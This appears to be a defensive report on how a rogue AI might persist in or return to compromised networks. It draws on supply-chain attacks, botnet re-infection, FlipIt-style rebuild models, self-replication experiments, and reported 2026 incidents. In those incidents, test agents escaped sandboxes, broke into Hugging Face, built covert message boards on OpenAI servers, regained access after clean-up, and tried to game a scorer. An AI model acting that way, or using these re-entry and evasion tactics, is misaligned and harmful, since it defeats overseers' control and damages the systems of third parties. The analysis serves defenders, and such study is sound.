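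Programs also contain libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain, so a company that trusts one supplier also trusts everyone that supplier relies on. In a Kaspersky survey cited in IT-Online's *Seven supply chain risks in 2027* (2026), 31% of companies said that in the previous 12 months they had faced a supply chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through a supplier.

### How spies altered SolarWinds' updates

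SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many US agencies and large companies used to monitor and manage their networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019. That October, the intruders tested whether they could insert their own code into Orion.

Programmers write source code, and a build server turns it into the program that customers install. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a tool that the intruders put on SolarWinds' build server. The tool waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' stored source code never changed, so a programmer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The company signed the altered program as usual and offered it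 to customers as an update.

Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation. It then collected information about the system and contacted the intruders, who decided which customers to pursue. In November, about eight months after the first altered update, the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems and traced it to Orion.

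Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of Orion. SolarWinds estimates in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some of the others never installed the update, and some ran Orion on servers without internet access. SolarWinds had reason to prefer a low figure and based it partly on a sample of internet records, but it said that government estimates agreed. The victims included nine US federal agencies. The intruders wanted intelligence, but GAO notes that their access would also have let them take far more destructive actions.

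### What CISA required before Orion could return

On 13 December 2020, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion software or switch it off immediately. They had to wait for CISA's instructions before installing SolarWinds' forthcoming patches or rebuilding the servers. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) added that they must label and isolate backups of the altered versions, so that nobody restored the backdoor by accident.

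The original order also told agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it. In January 2021 CISA replaced this with rules that depended on what investigators found. If the backdoor had only made its first contact with the intruders, an agency could resume using Orion after a thorough investigation and a report to CISA. If there were signs the intruders had gone further, the servers had to stay disconnected until the agency consulted CISA.

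To bring Orion back, an agency had to install a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media. It had to change every password and key Orion had used, block the server's internet access, and keep its logs for at least 180 days. It also had to use a release that the NSA had examined and found free of the known malicious code.

CISA warned that even this release carried some risk, because the intruders had probably studied Orion's code and might know of flaws that would remain after the backdoor was gone. They had also entered some networks without using Orion.

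Agencies where the intruders had gone further had to restore their networks in stages. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets a fixed order. Defenders cut the network off from the internet, reset the krbtgt account twice, and remove known malware. They then check the firmware of network devices against the manufacturers' hashes, reimage altered machines, and change all the remaining passwords and keys. They reconnect only after restarting every machine and verifying each step. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* told executives to expect several days without the internet.

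### A tax program, a patient volunteer and a worm

Attackers used M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to file taxes, to cause one large disruption. ESET found that the attackers had put a backdoor in at least three of the program's updates between April and June 2017. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, which then spread by itself through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine, including Maersk. Ukrainian police closed the channel by seizing the update servers a week later, after NotPetya had already wiped machines.

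In the XZ Utils case, the attacker joined the project that supplied the software. XZ Utils is a small compression library present in most Linux systems. In 2021, when a single volunteer maintained it, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an intruder into servers through their remote-login service.

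Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the library and announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after its release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. If it had reached those, new installation images would have contained it, and defenders would have reinstalled it each time they reimaged a server.

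Jia Tan needed more than two years to gain control of one library. An AI could pose as hundreds of helpful volunteers at once, though it would have to start long before the takeover. If a supplier already used the AI to write its software, the AI could tamper with the code without posing as a volunteer.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread automatically from one maintainer to the next through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for the programmer's npm publishing key and used it to publish infected versions of that person's own packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first wave.

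ChainDrop, a similar worm that appeared in August, is probably the most serious case of 2026 by potential reach. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 infected packages. OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* gives 2,212 malicious releases across 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a much higher count from the security company Aikido.

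The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly downloads, not a count of infected computers. Three packages account for most of them, with 148 to 154 million downloads a week each. These figures are probably so close because programmers usually install the three together, in which case the total counts many installations three times.

### What signatures and independent builds can show

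A valid signature did not protect Orion's customers, because SolarWinds had signed the backdoor along with the rest of the program.

Some npm packages also carry a provenance record, a signed statement of which automated process built the package and from what source code. In May 2026 attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a set of popular libraries, and published 84 malicious releases in six minutes. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, these were the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. ChainDrop's first malicious release had a valid record too. The records correctly showed that the packages came from the projects' own release processes, which the attackers controlled.

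A public log makes it harder to send a malicious release to only a few customers. The maker enters each release's fingerprint in a log that nobody can secretly edit, and computers refuse any update that isn't listed. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) describes attackers who altered a backup program's updates for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. If computers check for updates once a day at random times, a 10-minute window reaches about 0.7% of them (10/1,440). A log would help against such brief tampering because the attackers would have to list the malicious release where anyone could find it later.

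Reproducible builds help detect the kind of tampering that SolarWinds suffered. Programmers set up the build so that the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Several organisations can then build it separately and compare the results. If an intruder tampers with one build, the resulting program won't match the others. SolarWinds adopted a version of this idea after the attack and now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials. If an intruder had an independent 10% chance of getting into each one, the chance of altering all three would be 0.1%. The real chance is probably higher, because all three environments belong to one company.

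Comparing builds does not expose a backdoor in the source code, because every honest builder then produces the same backdoored program. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the packaged release but missing from the project's public source code, so comparing the two could have exposed it. But packaged releases often contain extra files for innocent reasons, and few people checked.

Attackers can also corrupt the tools that build software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture how a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) could insert a backdoor into whatever it compiled, including new copies of itself. Rebuilding everything from clean source with that compiler would restore the backdoor. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. Defenders compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result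 to compile the same source again, and check that the final program matches the original compiler. An AI could defeat the test only if it had corrupted both compilers in the same way.

### Old copies and slow restoration

Defenders can avoid a malicious update by restoring a copy made before the intrusion and stored offline, where the intruder couldn't change it. An Orion customer needed a copy from before late March 2020, while SolarWinds would have needed one from before January 2019, nearly two years before anyone discovered the intrusion.

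Old copies of software also lack later security fixes. CISA warned that earlier versions of Orion had no backdoor but had known vulnerabilities. Defenders can install an old copy on an isolated network and add the missing updates after checking them, but they then depend on the supplier again.

Waiting before installing new releases can help too. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious npm release from October 2026 that researchers detected about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have had only about 13 downloads by then. Waiting a week would have protected everyone else, but it would not have stopped the XZ Utils or SolarWinds backdoors. It also leaves machines without urgent security fixes for that week.

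Restoring a few machines first and watching them has a similar limit. A two-week trial of the altered Orion could have ended just as the backdoor became active. An AI could make its code wait longer, but it could not use the machines in the meantime.

### How far one supplier can take an intruder

Few other methods let an intruder reach as many machines as compromising a supplier does. Owners willingly install a supplier's updates, which also reach machines already in service, whereas a hidden chip gets only into newly built ones. After a mass compromise, thousands of organisations might download the same installation image in the same week, so an AI that had altered the image could regain many machines at once.

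But anyone who receives the update might notice the tampering. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing, independently of the others. With 100 recipients, the chance that at least one notices is about 1%. With 18,000, it is 1 − 0.9999^18,000, or about 83%. The real chance could be lower, because recipients often use the same security tools and may all miss the same thing. Still, one customer exposed the SolarWinds campaign, and one engineer exposed the XZ Utils backdoor.

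Once a malicious update is discovered, the maker can withdraw it and every customer can block it. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to use the update to gain other footholds before then, as the spies did with fewer than 100 of SolarWinds' customers. Early discovery would matter much less if the AI wanted only one decisive disruption. The attackers behind NotPetya had their update channel for more than ten weeks, then gave it up in a day to carry out a disruptive attack.

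A supplier can also reinfect its customers if its own clean-up is incomplete. In March 2026 attackers stole credentials from Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for security flaws. Its maker replaced the credentials, but iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that the attackers may have kept access to the new ones. Attackers compromised Trivy again later that month.

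Even replacing stolen credentials can cause damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the malware in the October release monitored the keys it had stolen for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and in some circumstances revoking a key could make it erase the victim's personal files. Defenders would be safer disconnecting the infected computer before revoking its keys.

### When the clean-up tool comes from the compromised supplier

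Security software is a particularly useful target because it usually has wide access to the machines it protects. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that an attacker had sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 servers through cPGuard, a security program for web hosts. The Trivy attack spread to security tools from Checkmarx. *Three Supply Chain Campaigns Hit npm, PyPI, and Docker Hub* (GitGuardian, 2026) describes another attack on Checkmarx in April 2026, in which the official copies of one of its scanners stole users' credentials.

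If defenders use such a tool to clean up after an AI, each scan can infect another machine. The tool can also report that an infected machine is clean, so defenders may reconnect infected machines and focus their cleanup on the wrong ones. Even a genuine fix is hard to trust, because it arrives through the same channel as the malware.

Agencies faced this problem when SolarWinds released its repaired version of Orion. The NSA examined the new version, which gave agencies a reason to trust it that didn't depend on SolarWinds. After a wider compromise, few organisations could get such help quickly. Defenders could still remove a suspect disk and examine it on a computer that had never run the compromised tool, using a scanner from an unrelated maker. A scanner stored offline since before the intrusion would be easier to trust but might not recognise newer malware. Defenders with only an old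 scanner would do better to wipe every machine, because wiping doesn't require recognising the malware.

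## Returning by repeated break-ins

An intruder who can quickly break in again doesn't need an implant that survives a clean-up. If defenders wipe a server on Monday and the intruder breaks in again on Tuesday, the intruder controls it for most of the week without hiding anything in its firmware. Another wipe would only remove the intruder until the next break-in, so defenders have to close the way in or stop the attacks at their source.

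### Mirai

Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016, turned home routers, cameras and video recorders into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled together. Its operators used the botnet to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Mirai scanned the internet for devices and tried 62 common factory usernames and passwords on them, according to CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that it had infected 600,000 devices at its peak.

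The malware existed only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. But so many infected devices were scanning for others to infect that a vulnerable device could be reinfected within minutes of restarting, according to Krebs on Security (2016). CISA therefore told owners to disconnect the device, restart it, and change the password before reconnecting it.

A new password was enough to protect a device from the original Mirai, but the wider threat continued through new versions. Someone published the code in September 2016, and by late November a version was spreading through a flaw in home routers instead of through passwords. By the time three men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating the original, other people were running their own versions. The Center for Internet Security's *The Mirai Botnet* says newer variants use recently discovered flaws.

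### The fight over the KV botnet

In December 2023 the FBI removed malware called KV from hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had been sending its attacks on US infrastructure through these routers to hide the source. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates.

Like Mirai, KV ran only in memory. The FBI deleted it remotely and blocked the routers' communication with the botnet's controllers. But the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that restarting a router would undo the block and leave the router open to reinfection. The department urged owners to replace the old routers.

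The operators tried to get their routers back. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the internet company Lumen, reports that they attacked for about 19 hours between 8 and 11 December and contacted 3,045 devices. Before that, they had exploited just over 100 devices a month. Their targets included about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Black Lotus Labs put the reinfection rate at about 21% because 630 of the devices communicated with the attackers' server on more than one day, but repeated contact doesn't prove that a device stayed infected.

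The operators also had backup control servers, which had begun running on 5 December, the day before a judge signed the first FBI warrant. Lumen blocked traffic to the main servers on 12 December and to the backups on 8 January. Black Lotus Labs saw no new control servers that month and judged that KV was no longer working. Many of the routers were still vulnerable, but the operators had lost the servers they needed to control them.

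In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard said Volt Typhoon had begun rebuilding KV, according to Vumetric's *Volt Typhoon rebuilds malware botnet following FBI disruption* (2024). Black Lotus Labs still described KV as largely defunct in 2026, so the rebuilding probably didn't get far, unless the two companies define the botnet differently.

A sister network called JDY, which searches the internet for vulnerable machines, did recover to roughly its earlier size. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024, but had more than 1,500 again by June 2026, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. It originally consisted of two Cisco router models and now includes devices from at least seven makers. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, says that JDY has more than doubled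 since the FBI's operation, which is true when measured from its low point.

Uren describes a cycle in which the United States disrupts Chinese botnets and their operators rebuild. In September 2026 the US government announced its third such disruption, counting the KV botnet as the first. The second, in 2024, cut off a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The botnet's operators tried to prevent this and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

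### Access that outlived the patch

Stolen credentials can let an intruder return after defenders fix the original flaw. When someone logs in to a remote-access system, the system gives their browser a session token, a piece of data that proves the login until the session ends. In 2023 attackers used a flaw called Citrix Bleed to steal tokens from Citrix's NetScaler equipment, so they could enter without a password or a second proof of identity.

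Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) dates the first attacks to late August, about six weeks before Citrix released a fix on 10 October. The fix didn't end existing sessions, so stolen tokens kept working until administrators terminated those sessions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers were still getting into organisations that had installed the fix. Field Effect's *Citrix NetScaler users urged to kill user sessions to stop the bleed* (2023) reports that Citrix was urging customers in November to terminate sessions.

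In July 2025 attackers similarly stole machine keys from servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A SharePoint server uses these keys to recognise data that it issued itself, so an intruder who had them could forge such data and get back into a patched server. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore told customers to change the keys as well as install the update.

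CISA wanted the keys changed both before and after the update, according to The Stack's *SharePoint attacks manual inspection key rotation critical says CISA*. An intruder still inside could have stolen the first new set before the update closed the flaw. Administrators then had to restart the web server, but only after removing any malicious modules from its settings, because the restart would load them again.

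These steps could end the intruders' access to one server, but they couldn't prevent anyone from finding another flaw. Rapid7 said the 2025 flaw appeared to bypass a patch Microsoft had released earlier the same month. In July 2026 attackers were stealing machine keys through a new SharePoint flaw, according to the security company watchTowr, quoted in TheNote's *Another SharePoint RCE exploited*.

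### When an infection dies out

A simple model from the study of disease shows when reinfection can outpace cleaning. Let I be the share of vulnerable devices that are infected. Each infected device attacks others at a rate β, and defenders clean each infected device at a rate γ. The share then changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI.

The first term counts new infections. It includes 1 − I because an attack on a device that is already infected adds nothing. When few devices are infected, each one infects about β/γ others before defenders clean it, so the infection persists only if β/γ is greater than 1. It then settles where new infections and cleaning balance, at the share

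I = 1 − γ/β.

Suppose each infected device makes one successful attack every 10 days, and defenders take an average of 30 days to clean it. Then β/γ is 3, and two-thirds of the devices are infected at any time. If defenders cut the cleaning time to five days, β/γ falls to 0.5 and the infection dies out, even though they never clean all the devices at once.

One big clean-up achieves much less if the rates stay the same. If defenders removed 99% of the infections in a day and then went back to taking 30 days to remove an infection, infections would return to half their former level in about ten weeks.

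The model fits Mirai better than KV because Mirai's infected devices found new victims themselves, whereas KV's operators attacked routers from a central server. A central attacker can start again even when no device is infected, so faster cleaning reduces infections but never ends them. To end them, defenders have to stop the attacker, which is why blocking KV's servers mattered so much.

### FlipIt

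Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) designed a game called *FlipIt* for contests like this one. An attacker and a defender compete to control a resource, such as a password, a computer or a whole network. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move lowers that player's score. Neither sees the other's moves, so defenders don't know whether they have lost a machine until they rebuild it.

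In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. The defender makes α₀ moves a day and the attacker α₁. If the attacker moves less often, the chance of an attack between two rebuilds is α₁/α₀. The attack comes halfway through that interval on average, so the attacker holds the resource for a share of the time equal to

α₁/(2α₀).

If the attacker moves more often, the same reasoning gives the defender a share of α₀/(2α₁), and the attacker holds the remaining

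1 − α₀/(2α₁).

Suppose defenders rebuild a server every 30 days and an intruder breaks in every 10 days. After each rebuild, the intruder returns in five days on average and keeps the server for the other 25, or about 83% of the time. If the defenders rebuild daily, the intruder keeps the server for an average of half a day out of every 10, or 5% of the time.

| Defenders rebuild every | Intruder breaks in every | Intruder's share of the time |
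|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 83% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 5 days | 10 days | 25% |
| 1 day | 10 days | 5% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 98% |

The last row should worry defenders who face an AI, because daily rebuilding is almost useless against an intruder who can return every hour. It is also impractical for most physical machines. Maersk needed ten days to reinstall its computers in an emergency. If a company repeated that work without a break, an intruder who returned every ten days would still control its computers half the time. Virtual machines are much easier to rebuild. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues say in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that defenders can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

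Even a 5% share of the time could be enough for a single disruption, since half a day is more than enough time to send a destructive command. Van Dijk and colleagues intended the game for attackers who want lasting control rather than those with a one-time mission.

Defenders can also rebuild a server so often that repeated break-ins aren't worthwhile. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile only if it gives the intruder more than six days of control. An intruder who doesn't know when the rebuilds happen keeps the server after each break-in for at most half the interval between rebuilds on average, so rebuilding more often than every 12 days is enough to make attacking not worthwhile. An intruder who learns the schedule can break in just after each rebuild and keep the server for nearly the whole interval, so defenders would have to rebuild more often than every six days. If AI lowered the threshold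 from six days of control to one hour, defenders would have to rebuild more often than every two hours against an intruder who doesn't know the schedule, and more often than every hour against one who does.

Bowers and colleagues recommend rebuilding at random intervals so that intruders can't predict the next one. Random timing helps less if the intruder notices the loss of access at once and can return immediately. KV's operators began their counter-attack within about two days of the first warrant.

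Break-ins also take time, whereas a move in the basic game succeeds instantly. *FlipThem*, a paper that extends the game to several resources, mentions a variant in which attacks take time. An intruder who needed ten days of work inside a server to take full control of it would never succeed if defenders rebuilt the server daily and each rebuild erased that work.

### Patches, isolation and the risk of exposure

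Both models assume the intruder can always try again, but a patch can make further attempts fail. If the intruder has only one way in and the defenders close it during the first rebuild, the intruder's share falls from 83% to zero. Isolating a server also prevents break-ins over the network for as long as it stays disconnected.

Each break-in also gives defenders a chance to discover the route the intruder used. Suppose they have a 5% chance of detecting each break-in and closing that route. An intruder who breaks in every 10 days would do so about 36 times a year and lose about two routes. One who returned after every daily rebuild would break in 365 times and lose about 18. Frequent rebuilding therefore uses up an intruder's routes faster, provided defenders look for signs of a break-in before they wipe the evidence.

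KV's operators tried to limit this risk by putting their malware online for only about an hour at a time. But their attempt to recover the botnet was so large that Black Lotus Labs could observe it, and Lumen blocked the operators' servers soon afterwards.

### The race between exploitation and patching

An intruder who loses one route into a system needs another, and newly announced flaws regularly provide them. In 2026, JDY increased its scanning for Fortinet security equipment immediately after a new flaw was announced. Black Lotus Labs says that such scanning can give attackers targets within hours. QScan, one of the two Chinese systems that the United States disrupted in September, had contributed to a database of nearly ten years of internet scans. Its operators could look up who used a vulnerable product as soon as they learned of the flaw. The July 2026 attacks on SharePoint began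 within hours of someone publishing working attack code.

These examples involve popular products and capable attackers, so the average flaw probably takes longer to exploit. But patching is often much slower. US agencies had three weeks to fix the AMI flaw in server management controllers, and repairs for the EDK II firmware flaw could take months. Sometimes no patch is available. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes that Microsoft released its emergency patch for SharePoint 2016 two days after the one for SharePoint 2019, while attacks were under way.

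Suppose attackers exploit a flaw six hours after its announcement and defenders patch it after 21 days. The defenders are exposed for 20 days and 18 hours. AI that let attackers exploit the flaw instantly would add only six hours to that, while AI that helped defenders patch in seven days would remove two weeks. So for flaws that are already public, defenders can gain more from speeding up than the fastest attackers can.

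AI could help attackers more by finding flaws that nobody else knows about. The researchers who found the solar-inverter flaw said AI had greatly sped up their work. Suppose each product on a network has an exploitable flaw a third of the time, independently of the others. With ten products, attackers would have at least one way in about 98% of the time. If AI doubled the rate at which attackers found flaws, even a much smaller network would seldom be closed to them.

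Software makers can use the same tools to find flaws first, and each fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs the update. But many owners can't keep up with the updates. Project Watershed 250, a pilot programme that the US government announced in September 2026, will offer AI and other security tools to water utilities in Texas. Uren points out that weaknesses must also be repaired once they are found, and that the programme provides no money for staff to do this. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. Old routers like those in the KV botnet are even harder to protect, because their makers no longer issue patches.

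### Where the next attack comes from

An intruder who can break in repeatedly does not have to hide on any particular machine, but does need somewhere else to work from. Volt Typhoon's hackers were in China, so they could plan another attack after the FBI had cleaned every router it could reach. A rogue AI would need its weights on a working computer somewhere, or simpler malware that could attack without the AI.

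If defenders cleaned one company's systems while the AI ran on rented servers abroad, the AI could break in again whenever it found a new flaw. Shutting down every running copy would leave no AI to direct another attack, although a worm like Mirai could keep spreading and the AI could be restarted from a stored copy of its weights. Defenders may not know whether any copies are still running. They would be safer keeping their most important machines disconnected until they found the source of the attacks or could no longer manage without the network.

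## What AI systems have shown about staying on machines they enter

An AI that can break into a computer may still be unable to stay there. To keep the machine, it would also need to copy a model onto it, avoid detection, and remain or return after defenders act. Most published evidence is about breaking in and copying.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that persistence had "only been demonstrated in certain laboratory settings". By persistence they mean that an AI keeps operating despite attempts to shut it down, so their judgement also covers an AI copying itself to other machines. In one laboratory study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights. But models could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. The report described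 a large gap between these demonstrations and robust persistence.

Some tests treat staying on a machine as a separate ability. RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues released in 2025, has one group of tasks for copying a model to a computer and another for persisting there over long periods. The team concluded that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

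### Entering a server and copying a model to it

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the address of a server with one deliberate and fairly simple weakness. Each agent had to break in, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the copy then answered requests.

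Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%), excluding attempts in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no access to theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. The result is evidence that Opus 4.6 can install a model on a hacked server, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

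| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 could already take over these servers in every attempt, so all of the later Claude models' improvement came from installing the copy.

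The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Outside experts also told the magazine that moving such large files across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. The targets were vulnerable by design, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection. They also acknowledge that finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors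 is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

No defender tried to find or remove the copies, so the experiment didn't test whether they could stay. Palisade's public simulator doesn't test this either. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, on the assumption that it never ran out of targets.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing survival. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that an AI system could copy itself to avoid being shut down, but they had already given it access to the machine that would hold the copy.

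### Anthropic's three incidents

AI agents have also entered real organisations' systems by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were taking part in a hacking exercise that another company hosted. Their instructions described an offline simulation, but the exercise was connected to the internet.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious package for PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

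The package shows that an AI can get code onto other people's machines without copying itself there. The count of 15 shows how many machines the code reached, but not how long it stayed on any of them or whether it could have survived a clean-up. The gap between April and the disclosure in July doesn't establish this either, because an intruder can be gone long before anyone discloses the intrusion.

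### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass.

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they were inside for roughly two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists persistence among their activities on the last day, so they made some attempt to stay. They had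 also stolen credentials for Hugging Face's private network and used them to connect an outside machine to it.

To end the access, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers.

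Neither company has reported that the agents later returned to Hugging Face. This is only weak evidence that the clean-up would have kept determined agents out, because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July anyway and the agents had no evident interest in Hugging Face beyond the test. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

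The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers and controlling Hugging Face's machines from there. If OpenAI had left them running, they could have attacked again after Hugging Face had rebuilt everything.

### Seen but not stopped

OpenAI's own network is a better test of whether agents can stay on machines and return to them, because the agents were active there for weeks. Their main target was Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. In May they began leaving notes for one another on it, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 June they gained administrator access.

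A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access until late on 4 July, when their heavy use made the server unavailable. They lasted eight days because the people who noticed them didn't recognise an intrusion, so the incident provides little evidence of their ability to hide.

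Other evidence also suggests that AI agents were weak at hiding. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* found that agents were much worse at stealth than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. But those systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models do their hardest reasoning in written text that a monitor can read, so evading monitoring would be much harder for them than it was for the researcher.

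### How the agents got back into OpenAI's systems

On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had blocked the flaws the agents had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory.

OpenAI had started new agents and put them in an environment with another hole in it, so the agents that rebuilt the message board had not survived the clean-up as an implant would. But the habit of building one may have carried over in the model. According to OpenAI, the new agents used a model that had been in training while the first board existed. If the model learned the habit then, cleaning the server could not have removed it.

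A second return came on 19 July, when agents using a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI notes that they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" because they could create new credentials at any time.

The next clean-up was far more thorough. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages. It also reimaged the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole group of servers. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving the family of models was shut down, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. On 29 July, six days after reporting the shutdown, it found another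 version from the same family still in light use and shut it down. OpenAI had missed this version even though it owned every machine involved and could search them freely.

This is the best public evidence so far that AI agents can regain access after defenders act, and both returns were new break-ins of the kind the re-entry models describe. The evidence is limited, though. The defenders aimed the first clean-up at one server, before they understood what the agents were doing, and the second return relied on a key that had been left exposed. It is also unknown whether the agents could have regained access after the 20 July clean-up, because OpenAI switched off the AI models as well.

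METR concluded in its early-2026 review that agents at the leading AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still describes current abilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it is not a new assessment made in light of the July attack.

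### Why the model would not fit in the firmware

An implant in a computer's boot firmware can survive a reimage, but there is too little space there for a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at one byte per parameter. A typical flash chip for boot firmware might hold 32 MB, about 30,000 times less. At the same one byte per parameter, a model with only 32 million parameters would fill the chip and leave no room for the firmware.

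The table shows the same calculation for smaller models. It also shows the number of graphics processors with 80 GB of memory needed just to hold the weights, and the time needed to copy them over a fast data-centre link (1.25 GB a second) or a slower office connection (12.5 MB a second).

| Parameters | Size | Multiple of a 32 MB chip | Graphics processors | Fast link | Office connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
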